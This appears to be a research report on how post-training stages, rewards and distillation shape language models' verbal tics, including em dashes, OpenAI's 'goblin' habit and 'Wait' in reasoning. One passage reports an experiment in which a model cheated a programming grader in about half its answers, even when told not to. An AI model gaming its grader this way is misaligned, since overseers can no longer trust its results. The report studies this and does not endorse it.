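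Models may also have learned em dashes from professional writers. TBPN Digest's *Has AI ruined the em dash* (2025) relays the claim that professionals use them 4.4 times as often as the average person. If so, developers who favour well-edited text would unintentionally make dashes more frequent in the training data, much as OLMo 3's developers did with any phrase common on the web pages they repeated.

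Freeburg attributes the em dashes to Markdown. In Markdown, hyphens introduce list items and rows of hyphens separate sections, so a model may learn to associate dashes in general with a break between units. The em dash is the dash that can mark such a break within ordinary prose, though it isn't part of Markdown's syntax. This would explain why GPT-4.1 dropped its headings and lists when told to avoid Markdown but kept most of its em dashes.

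That observation is weaker evidence than it seems. The instruction listed headers, bullet points, bold text and lists but not dashes, so a model might keep them for any reason. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped nearly all of its dashes under the same instruction, although under the theory they should have remained. Across the twelve models, the rates of Markdown and dashes have a correlation of about 0.57, but seven of the models come from two developers, and training that rewards a polished appearance could increase both rates. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to disprove, because it attributes high rates to fine-tuning that amplified the tendency and low rates to fine-tuning that suppressed it.

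Raters could also have liked dashes because they make prose look educated or precise. None of these sources tested this, but researchers could easily do so by replacing the dashes in answers with commas or full stops and asking raters which version they prefer. As with "delve", raters who now associate dashes with chatbots might answer differently from those who trained the early models.

Other explanations start from the fact that models write one token at a time. Lamba's *The Optionality Trap* describes Maria Sukhareva's argument that a dash is often shorter than the words that would otherwise link two clauses. It also mentions the idea that a dash is a safe choice because many kinds of continuation can follow it. Neither explains why the two Llama Instruct models use no dashes, since they also write one token at a time. These advantages may contribute to dash use, but training can evidently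 override them.

### Changes between versions

The models' use of dashes has changed quickly. The *Economist* study that Gruber quoted in August 2026 found that only Claude still used more dashes than human writers. For the study, chatbots wrote their own versions of the magazine's articles from AI-generated summaries. It compared 1.2 million words of human and machine prose and also checked the machine texts against American journalism and successful novels. The chatbots used fewer commas and semicolons than people did, and hardly any parentheses, so Claude's dashes can't come from a general tendency to use more punctuation.

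Freeburg's counts show that dash use varies widely among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o used 4.12 dashes per 1,000 words, the later GPT-4.1 used 10.62, and GPT-5.4 used 1.43. These differences can't come from something all language models share, such as training on large amounts of human text. OpenAI must have changed something that affects dash use, intentionally or not.

The fall to 1.43 doesn't show why GPT-4.1 used so many em dashes. A developer can suppress a habit at a different stage from the one that created it, so even if OpenAI reduced the dashes entirely through new rewards, pretraining could still have been their source. Two finished models can also use dashes equally often for different reasons. One base model might write ten per 1,000 words until preference training brings it down to one, while another writes one from the start and later training leaves that rate alone.

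The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 may be more informative, because whatever caused it was new or had become stronger. But a new version can differ in its pretraining text, example answers and rewards all at once, and an outsider who sees only the outputs can't separate their effects.

In November 2025, TBPN Digest reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT would now obey a custom instruction to avoid em dashes. The announcement doesn't settle where the dashes come from, because a model can get better at following that instruction without changing how many dashes it uses by default. The experiments are consistent with such an improvement. When told not to use dashes, GPT-4.1 still wrote 3.86 per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 wrote none.

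Freeburg cites another post by Altman as evidence that OpenAI had adjusted the default rate of em dashes. In one place the paper describes the change as a response to users' preferences, and in another as a deliberate increase. If OpenAI did increase the rate deliberately, at least some of the dashes came from a decision made after pretraining. We still wouldn't know whether it did so through example answers, rewards or the system prompt.

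## How did ChatGPT come to mention goblins so often?

Outsiders can only guess what OpenAI changed when its models began to use more or fewer em dashes, but the company searched its own rewards and training data to explain another habit. OpenAI's blog post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) examines ChatGPT's growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes a user who said that GPT-5.5 couldn't stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". OpenAI attributes the habit mainly to a reward meant for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

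### Tracing the word to a reward

OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so the company looked into some of its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52 per cent. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so "goblin" could have gone from three mentions in a million answers to eight, or from three in a thousand to eight. It is also hard to infer the cause from the rise alone, since a new model changes the frequency of many words and the researcher had picked these two because they stood out.

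A larger increase followed GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained of "goblin" appearing in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting added a system prompt describing the model as a "playful and wise AI mentor" and telling it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions.

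Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or 26.7 times their share. The remaining 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, or 0.342 times their share. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest (26.7/0.342).

OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly, but the concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality doesn't show that a reward caused the habit. A system prompt that asks for playful language could produce goblins without special training, and people who choose that personality may talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

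To audit the reinforcement learning, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but there must have been at least 21 to produce that percentage. If the result was 16 out of 21, it would occur by chance about once in 75 tries, assuming that the datasets were independent and the reward was equally likely to favour either kind of output. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance. OpenAI also doesn't say how much higher the scores were, which the amplification formula requires, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far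 the reward should have spread the word.

The audit compared answers to the same task, but those answers could differ in more than their use of "goblin". An answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, which suggests that the reward favoured a type of metaphor rather than one particular word. Penalising only "goblin" might therefore lead a model to mention other creatures more often.

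### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. It reports that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and concludes that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

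This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under all of them. The amplification formula omits this effect because it describes the theoretical optimum, where a reward under one prompt would not change responses to other prompts.

But if mentions grew proportionally throughout, with and without the Nerdy prompt, the reward can't have caused the concentration of mentions under Nerdy that led OpenAI to identify the reward as a cause. The prompt or the users must have caused it. Suppose that mentions per 100,000 responses tripled from 780 to 2,340 with the prompt and from 10 to 30 without it. The rate with the prompt would be 78 times the rate without it both before and after the reward.

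But the growth may not have been proportional throughout. The Indian Express captions one of OpenAI's charts as showing that mentions of goblins increased in GPT-5.4 "especially for the Nerdy personality", which would mean the gap widened. Samples taken during training don't have to match what users see, so both findings could be correct, but OpenAI doesn't reconcile them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread by fine-tuning two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin". They used a single system prompt for each training run, then tried other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt largely prevented this.

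| Model | Training | Answers with a goblin, training prompt | Answers with a goblin, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT with the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary SFT | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT with the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The result was different for a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy. The goblin rate with that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average rate without it, so the habit was mostly confined to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues think that training spreads most when the prompt leaves the model close to its usual assistant behaviour. Across all their experiments, the further a prompt moved the model's internal states from their usual position, the more confined the trained habit tended to be (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

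By that account, most of the goblins should have appeared only under the Nerdy prompt, because it is so distinctive. One possible reason they spread to other prompts is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, whereas these goblin experiments used only SFT. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to solve programming problems with a grader that it could cheat. The model then cheated in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. However, cheating earns reward on any such problem, so it may spread more readily than a figure of speech.

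Earlier training may also affect how far a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to be sycophantic under one system prompt, and the sycophancy spread more to other prompts when they had first taught the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, which could make their habits harder to confine to one prompt, but nobody has tested this on those models.

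### From the reward to the next model

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. OpenAI attributes this to a loop between reinforcement learning and SFT. The reward makes playful answers more common, and some of these mention goblins. The developer then uses answers sampled from the model as SFT examples, and a model trained on them learns to imitate the goblin mentions. If that model's answers become SFT examples in turn, the habit can continue after the original reward is removed.

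We can use the Nerdy figures to estimate how strong this effect could be. If a developer collected SFT examples in the same proportions as ChatGPT's responses and removed the system prompts, 2.5 per cent of the examples would be Nerdy answers, with 78 times as many goblins as ordinary answers. The average example would contain 0.025 × 78 + 0.975 × 1 = 2.9 times as many goblins as an ordinary answer. A new model that imitated the examples faithfully would mention goblins almost three times as often in ordinary use, even if it was never trained with the Nerdy prompt or reward.

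OpenAI doesn't say whether it mixed its data in this way. It searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found "many" examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", but it doesn't say how many there were, or how many came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. Some may have been legitimate, as most mentions of frogs turned out to be. So the search shows that GPT-5.5's training data contained these words, but not that the loop produced those examples. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the post doesn't make clear whether the Nerdy reward was still in use then.

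If the loop did operate, a comparison of GPT-5.5's checkpoints would make the example answers look like the source of a habit that an earlier model's reward had spread. OLMo 3 could pick up GPT-4.1's habits in the same way, but here the habit could pass between models from the same developer.

### Did the remedies work?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

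Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the Nerdy personality was retired, but the model may still have had the habit. If the former Nerdy users had simply received ordinary responses, goblin mentions per response would have fallen by about two thirds without any change to the model. The instruction in Codex likewise suppresses the word without retraining the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

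A better test would be to count mentions of goblins in models that OpenAI trained after removing the reward and filtering the data, with no instruction against mentioning them. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Even if the goblins disappeared, we couldn't tell which of the two changes was responsible. Filtering the data could remove the habit from a new model whether the examples came from the Nerdy reward or somewhere else.

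### How strong is the case?

This is the best-documented case of a reward spreading a verbal tic in a deployed chat model. OpenAI could see which reward favoured the word and track the word's frequency during training, whereas studies of "delve" and em dashes have had to infer what happened from finished models or other companies' checkpoints. The press sometimes stated the conclusion more firmly than OpenAI did. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) said that a single reward mechanism taught the Nerdy personality to favour creatures, while OpenAI called the reward one of many small incentives and said that its evidence "suggests" transfer.

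Outsiders can check that mentions of goblins rose, but not why. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI's explanation came out, quotes Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Arena plotted how often OpenAI's models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll", with no instruction suppressing those words, and confirmed the rise.

The blogger's own tests show how easily an outsider could miss the habit. Asked for a favourite word beginning with *g* and ending with *n*, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never, the reverse of what users had noticed. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers to a more open question about fantasy and adventure. The blogger took these results as evidence that RLHF was not the cause, but the tic consisted of metaphors, which a one-word answer can't contain. Ten answers without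 a goblin are also compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

OpenAI's account has gaps that only the company could fill. It gives no goblin rate for a base model, so we don't know how common such metaphors were before post-training. Programmers and engineers have long blamed faults on gremlins, so a base model could have learned such metaphors from their writing. OpenAI connected the reward to the habit only after GPT-5.4, and it doesn't show that the same reward caused the first rise in GPT-5.1.

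OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with the Nerdy reward removed and everything else unchanged. Some other reward, such as one for lively explanations, could therefore be partly responsible for the increase in goblin mentions that OpenAI tracked during training in responses without the Nerdy prompt. The audit makes that less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out from the others, but only a second training run could show how often the model would have mentioned goblins without that reward.

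Even with that run, the case wouldn't settle where older tics come from. "Delve" was already notorious in the spring of 2024, and em dashes are common in the writing of models from several developers, which don't share OpenAI's rewards. The goblin mentions were also unusually easy to trace because they clustered in one personality, which gave OpenAI a reason to examine that personality's reward. A reward applied to every answer would have left no such clue. The tics that developers manage to trace may therefore have the most unusual causes.

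The goblin case weakens one argument against rewards as the source of "delve", which is that Juzek and Ward's raters disliked the word in scientific abstracts. The reward that spread it could have applied to some other kind of writing, just as the Nerdy reward applied to a small part of ChatGPT's training. To find out, OpenAI would have to audit the rewards it used for ChatGPT-3.5 in the same way.

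## Which stage of post-training changes wording most?

OpenAI counted uses of "goblin" through reinforcement learning but not in a base model, so its counts can't show how the training stages compare. The published checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 allow that comparison, and several groups made it in 2026. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things and treated the base model differently. Parikh found the largest change at SFT, while Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a large one at DPO.

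### Learning to answer

In the one-word test, Parikh scored each answer by how unusual it was among the answers of all the other models. For a given prompt, let *n* be the number of times the other models gave the answer, *N* the total number of answers they gave, and *V* the number of different answers in circulation. The "answer-choice surprisal" is

−log₂((*n* + 1)/(*N* + *V*)).

The added 1 keeps the score finite when nobody else gave the answer. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", 790 of them were "oak", and there were ten different answers in all. "Oak" then scores 0.09 bits, while a tree that no other model named scores 9.7. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely. A model's overall score is its average across 96 prompts, so a model that mostly gives the same answers as the others scores low.

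Parikh ran each checkpoint 20 times per prompt and scored it against 105 finished models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

*Average surprisal in bits. The brackets give the share of answers that match the finished models' favourite.*

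SFT accounts for 92 per cent of the total fall in OLMo 3.1 32B and 81 per cent in OLMo 3 7B. In Tülu 3, the two later stages move the model slightly away from the other models' answers.

Part of what SFT does is teach the model to answer at all. To control for this, Parikh also compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to the six or so most common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent for a random ranking. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 per cent both before and after SFT.

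SFT did raise the favourite's share of the probability among those few answers in this model, from 44 to 58 per cent. That is a log-odds increase of about 0.6, compared with 1.4 for the rise from 23 to 54 per cent in the sampled answers. The two increases aren't strictly comparable, because they average over categories and allow different sets of answers. Still, they suggest that learning to answer may account for more than half of SFT's apparent effect. Without the same figures for DPO and RL, we can't tell whether SFT is still the largest step on this measure.

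Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found something similar when they prompted base models for metaphors. Given the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, 87 per cent of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same addition, 85 per cent of OLMo 3 7B's metaphors and 76 per cent of Qwen3 8B's compared time to a thief. The effect was weaker for nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, where the most common image made up between 16 and 56 per cent of the metaphors.

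These base models could already produce the uniform answers of a chat model, and they needed only a few polite words to do so. But the researchers supplied those words, so the experiment doesn't explain why a tuned model would start with "Sure!", the habit that users would call a tic.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness comes from pretraining. But pretraining data can include other chatbots' writing. OLMo 3's developers, for example, added Tülu 3's example chats to its pretraining data. A base model could have learned from those chats that text beginning "Sure! Happy to help." continues with a conventional answer. The base models' favourites also depended on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the well-known metaphors in another prompt with ones about nature, the model's images shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. A phrase therefore has no single starting probability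 in a base model to compare with its probability at later stages.

### What example answers can add

SFT might only bring out favourites that the base model already has. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small public collection of model answers. They added 30 metaphors to teach the model the form "[topic] is a [image]", none of them about the five test topics. They asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic. It had a favourite image for four of the five, although no example had used those images.

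They repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each test topic. If the extra metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the new metaphors, compared with only 1 to 12 per cent for the sixth most common image. Food images, which the model had never produced, didn't spread to the new metaphors at all. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of cases.

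SFT can introduce sameness as well as amplify it, although Fortier and colleagues say it can only amplify it. In their own experiment, the model learned the food metaphor about time from five to seven copies, less than 1 per cent of the training examples. A commercial developer's SFT data could contain an opener like "Great question" thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues also used SFT alone to get two small models to mention goblins in more than half of their answers. The metaphor experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a phrase needs fewer examples if the base model already favours it.

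SFT may have introduced the word "serendipity". The word made up 46 per cent of the 105 finished models' answers to "Pick a word". In OLMo 3.1 32B, it first appeared after SFT, in 14 per cent of answers, and then became rarer. Parikh found it in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples show a model using an invented software tool that picks random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. OLMo could have learned from these examples that "serendipity" is a suitable random word.

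Parikh treats this as a correlation and proposes training a model with and without those examples. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 never said "serendipity" in 50 attempts at any stage, which is some reason to doubt that the examples cause the habit. If the 7B model saw the same examples as the 32B model, they weren't enough to produce the habit in every model, although 50 attempts could miss a low rate.

OLMo's checkpoints also can't explain why finished commercial models use "serendipity" so often, since OLMo's own rate ended at 2 per cent. DPO made the word rarer even as it brought the 32B model's answers as a whole closer to those of other models. An average across many prompts can hide an opposite change in one word, so SFT's large average effect and DPO's small one may not hold for a particular tic.

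How often people write a word doesn't explain these preferences very well. By general word frequency, "serendipity" ranked 113th among the 122 answers that the finished models gave to "Pick a word". For only 14 of the 96 prompts was the models' favourite answer also the one most common in general writing. "Potato" is more common in writing than "carrot", but when asked for a vegetable, the models named "potato" in 4 of 828 answers. Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in pretraining text couldn't by itself predict which answers models settle on.

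Pretraining may still be partly responsible, because the base models' rankings predicted the favourites far better than chance. A base model learns which words tend to follow a particular context, which a general frequency list doesn't record.

### After supervised fine-tuning

Fortier and colleagues studied when a model's answers become similar to one another. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and sampled 50 answers per prompt at every stage after the base model. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then averaged the similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers to the same prompt.

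After SFT, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 on most prompts, out of a maximum of 1. DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly, and nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers after each stage. But the prompts came from a set that researchers already knew to produce similar answers, so 0.7 isn't a typical level. The comparison also starts at the end of SFT, so it can't show how much more alike SFT made the answers.

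Qiu and colleagues used embeddings to measure the distance between OLMo 3 7B's and Tülu 3 8B's answers to the same prompts. DPO reduced the distance by about a third, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172, and RLVR reduced it by another 5 per cent, to 0.164. The two models also shared more wording after DPO.

The base models served only as a reference because they needed three example answers in the prompt. Even with these examples, up to 24 per cent of their answers were irrelevant, unfinished or otherwise unusable, compared with less than 4 per cent for most tuned models.

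A model's answers can become more like one another without becoming more like another model's. Suppose SFT leads one model to begin every answer with "Great question" and another to begin every answer with "Certainly". Each model's openings are now perfectly consistent, but they differ from the other model's. If DPO then leads both models to use "Great question", their openings become identical, but neither model becomes more consistent. Fortier and colleagues, who measure consistency within a model, would correctly find nearly all the change at SFT, while Qiu and colleagues, who measure the distance between models, would correctly find it at DPO.

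| Study | What it compares | Treatment of the base model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | One model's short answers with those of 105 others | Included, with raw text to continue | Largest step at SFT |
| Fortier and colleagues | One model's full answers with one another | Left out of the stage comparison | Strong sameness by the end of SFT, modest rises later |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two models' full answers with each other | A reference only, with three examples | Large fall in distance at DPO |

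Leaving out the base model would change Parikh's answer too. The step from SFT to DPO would then be the largest in both OLMo models, at 0.26 and 0.38 bits. In Tülu 3, the final step would be the largest, and it makes the model's answers more unusual. So part of the disagreement over SFT and DPO is about whether learning to answer counts as a change in wording.

Other researchers have reached different answers. Parikh cites Liu (2026) as placing the loss of variety within a model at preference optimisation. Parikh also cites Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), who studied requests for random choices. They compare training to the growth of a crystal, saying that during SFT a model forms around answers the base model already contained, and that it settles further during preference training. Qiu and colleagues cite Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) as finding that the stage at which variety collapses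 depends on the training data and the pipeline.

That last finding fits the rest of the evidence best. Yang and colleagues found that SFT narrowed OLMo 2's choices more than DPO did at one model size, and less at the other. Peng and colleagues could track two model families through DPO, and in both, the use of "not X, but Y" rose more at DPO than at SFT.

Two DeepSeek models are another example of how much the recipe matters. DeepSeek made V3-0324 by running a new round of post-training on its V3 base model, and made V3.2 from the same base through continued training and a new reinforcement learning method. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in Parikh's test and V3.2 scored 3.23, so V3.2's answers were typically only a third as likely as V3-0324's to come from other models. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7.

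The gap shrank from 1.62 to 0.55 bits at a requested temperature of 0, so about two thirds of it came from V3.2 choosing more widely when sampled, and the rest from different first choices. Parikh attributes the gap to training after the base model, which is reasonable because the models don't come from separate pretraining runs. But "continued training" can include more text of the kind used in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate post-training as this report defines it. It also doesn't separate SFT from reinforcement learning, but it does show that later training can make a model's answers more varied as well as less varied.

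### From answers to wording

Choosing "oak" is like choosing "delve" in that the model had other acceptable options. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the models' answers, compared with 31 per cent of people's first responses when they were asked to list trees. The one-word limit didn't create this preference. When Parikh removed it, "oak" was still the first tree the models named 95 per cent of the time.

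But a model asked for a tree has to choose one, while it can answer a question without praising it. A tic can also appear several times in one answer, and whether it is needed depends on the surrounding text. Parikh says the test doesn't cover tone or style.

Embedding scores are even less informative about tics. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. The embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but only 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the weaker correlation could be chance. In a larger set of 500 pairs, the scores were almost unrelated to whether both answers began with a stock opener (−0.04). A model could therefore start or stop saying "Great question" during DPO without much effect on the figures of 0.252, 0.172 and 0.164 above.

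Fortier and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting repeated words and phrases. By this measure, outputs were again very similar after SFT and became more so later. These counts measure wording more directly, but they still don't separate tics from repeated content.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each answer began with a pleasantry or a comment such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question". In 18 finished models, two answers by the same model to the same prompt differed on this 6.8 per cent of the time, while answers by two different models differed 32.4 per cent of the time.

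The first figure suggests that, on a typical prompt, a model uses an opener either nearly every time or hardly ever, though individual models and prompts will vary. If a model uses an opener with probability *p* on a given prompt, the chance that only one of two answers will use it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 6.8 per cent when *p* is about 3.5 or 96.5 per cent.

In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, differences in opener use became pronounced at SFT and had grown further by the end of RLVR, while the content of the two models' answers became more similar. Models may therefore converge on content at a different stage from the one at which they gain or lose a verbal habit.

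The difference can grow even if neither model starts using openers more than the other. If two models each use an opener in 10 per cent of their answers, chosen independently, a pair of answers will differ 18 per cent of the time. If both use it in 40 per cent, a pair will differ 48 per cent of the time. A comparison of how stages affect tics should therefore start with each model's own rate.

These results suggest that the most important stage may differ between tics. SFT seems especially important for openers, since every example answer shows a model how to begin. For contrasts, which can appear anywhere in an answer, the evidence from open models points more towards preference training. This is still a hypothesis, because most of the evidence on openers comes from only two post-training pipelines.

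### "Wait" and reinforcement learning

RLVR had little effect on the measures above, but those tests mostly covered short answers and conversation. RLVR could matter more in the reasoning that some models write before answering. Such models often write "Wait" and then check or reverse a step. This is useful for correcting mistakes, but it is a tic when there is nothing to correct.

As explained earlier, a reward for correct answers can raise a word's frequency only to the share of correct attempts that contain it. On a hard problem, that share can be much higher than the word's original frequency. Suppose a model writes "Wait" in 2 per cent of its attempts. If 30 per cent of those attempts are correct but only 1 per cent of the others are, the word appears in 38 per cent of correct attempts. Rewards on hard problems could therefore make an occasional self-correction frequent. The model might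 then carry the habit over to easy problems, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins may have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

The example assumes that the model sometimes wrote "Wait" before RLVR. None of the stage comparisons above counts the word in a base model, so they don't settle whether RLVR started this habit or only strengthened it. Finding "Wait" in the output of OLMo 3's base model wouldn't show that the model had learned it from people, because its late pretraining included reasoning written by other models. Comparing the base model with the RL-Zero models, which went straight to reinforcement learning, would at least show how much RLVR adds without SFT.

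In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) ask whether RLVR can lead a model to write in ways that people don't, which they call "language drift". Their example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" instead of "Only owners can merge". They don't trace that sentence to a training stage.

They measure drift as KL(*P* ‖ *p*₁), where *P* is the way people would write the reasoning and answer and *p*₁ is the trained model. They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can move any distance from human language without lowering the reward. SFT does set a limit, because the model must not get worse at predicting its example answers. But that limit needn't be strict. If the examples came from a model full of tics, a model that imitated them perfectly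 would have the tics too.

The proof for RLVR assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty described earlier and a reward between 0 and 1, ideal training can't reduce any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Drift can therefore grow by at most 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1 and 1,000 when β is 0.001, so a small β makes the limit very loose. Sullivan and Koller also stress that their result concerns what RLVR permits, and that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself.

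They suspect that drift happens when a model has to discover a new way to solve a task. They tested this by training three small base models on school mathematics problems with either RLVR or SFT, using five random seeds for each combination. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they cut it off at various points and had three other models guess the final answer without seeing the question.

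| Base model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

*The last column is the area between the two legibility curves for checkpoints of similar accuracy. A negative number means that the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR.*

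RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than SFT did, but not Qwen's. Before training, Qwen often answered correctly but lost credit because it went on to write more questions. Counting those correct answers raises its initial accuracy to about 61 per cent. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering, so it had less need to discover anything new.

This fits the hypothesis, but one exception among three models can't establish it, since Qwen also differs from the others in its pretraining. The legibility test also has a weakness, because SFT trained the models to imitate the problem set's own worked solutions, and the guessing models may have found that style familiar. Reasoning can also be hard to follow without unusual wording, because it is confused or leaves the decisive step until the end.

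The runs also drifted in different directions. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by RLVR from the same base with different random seeds were worse at following one another's reasoning than the equivalent SFT models were. If larger models behave the same way, this drift should produce habits peculiar to one model. It would not easily explain why reasoning models from several developers use "Wait". That habit more likely has a shared cause, such as similar training text, reasoning copied from other models, or the fact that stopping to check a step often helps.

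## Can a model inherit a tic from another model's writing?

Copied reasoning could explain why models from several developers write "Wait", because developers now train on a great deal of text that other models wrote. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the model that wrote the text the teacher and the model trained on it the student. It happens during SFT when a developer has an older or rival model write the example answers. It can also happen during pretraining, when a developer adds machine-written text on purpose or collects web pages that people wrote with a chatbot. In both cases, a phrase that one company's raters liked can spread to a model they did not rate.

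### Who writes the example answers?

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on Ant Group's Ling models, gives a practical reason for using machine-written answers: human-written text is running short, and hiring people to write more is slow and expensive. Few developers publish enough detail to show how much they rely on such answers, but the Allen Institute does.

For Tülu 3, the institute kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. If a prompt had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, the institute used GPT-4o to write a new one. The table sorts the 939,344 SFT examples by writer, using the descriptions in *Tulu 3* (2024). For one large set of programming answers, it relies on *Nile-Chat* (2025), which reuses the data and attributes those answers to GPT-4 models.

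| Writer | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 299,920 | 31.9% |
| GPT-4 models | 207,276 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34,999 | 3.7% |
| People | 16,872 | 1.8% |
| Mixed or unspecified | 380,277 | 40.5% |

Models therefore wrote at least 58 per cent of the examples, and OpenAI's models wrote most of those. The true share is higher, because the last row mixes synthetic safety data with older language-processing tasks.

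For verbal tics, the general conversations matter more than the total, because a phrase like "Great question" is unlikely to appear in a table-conversion exercise. Tülu 3 has about 117,000 examples in its general category, and 86 per cent of them are real users' conversations with GPT-4. When the developers left these conversations out, the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges chat answers, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. So the conversations changed how the model answers people, though the score doesn't show which phrases it learned from them.

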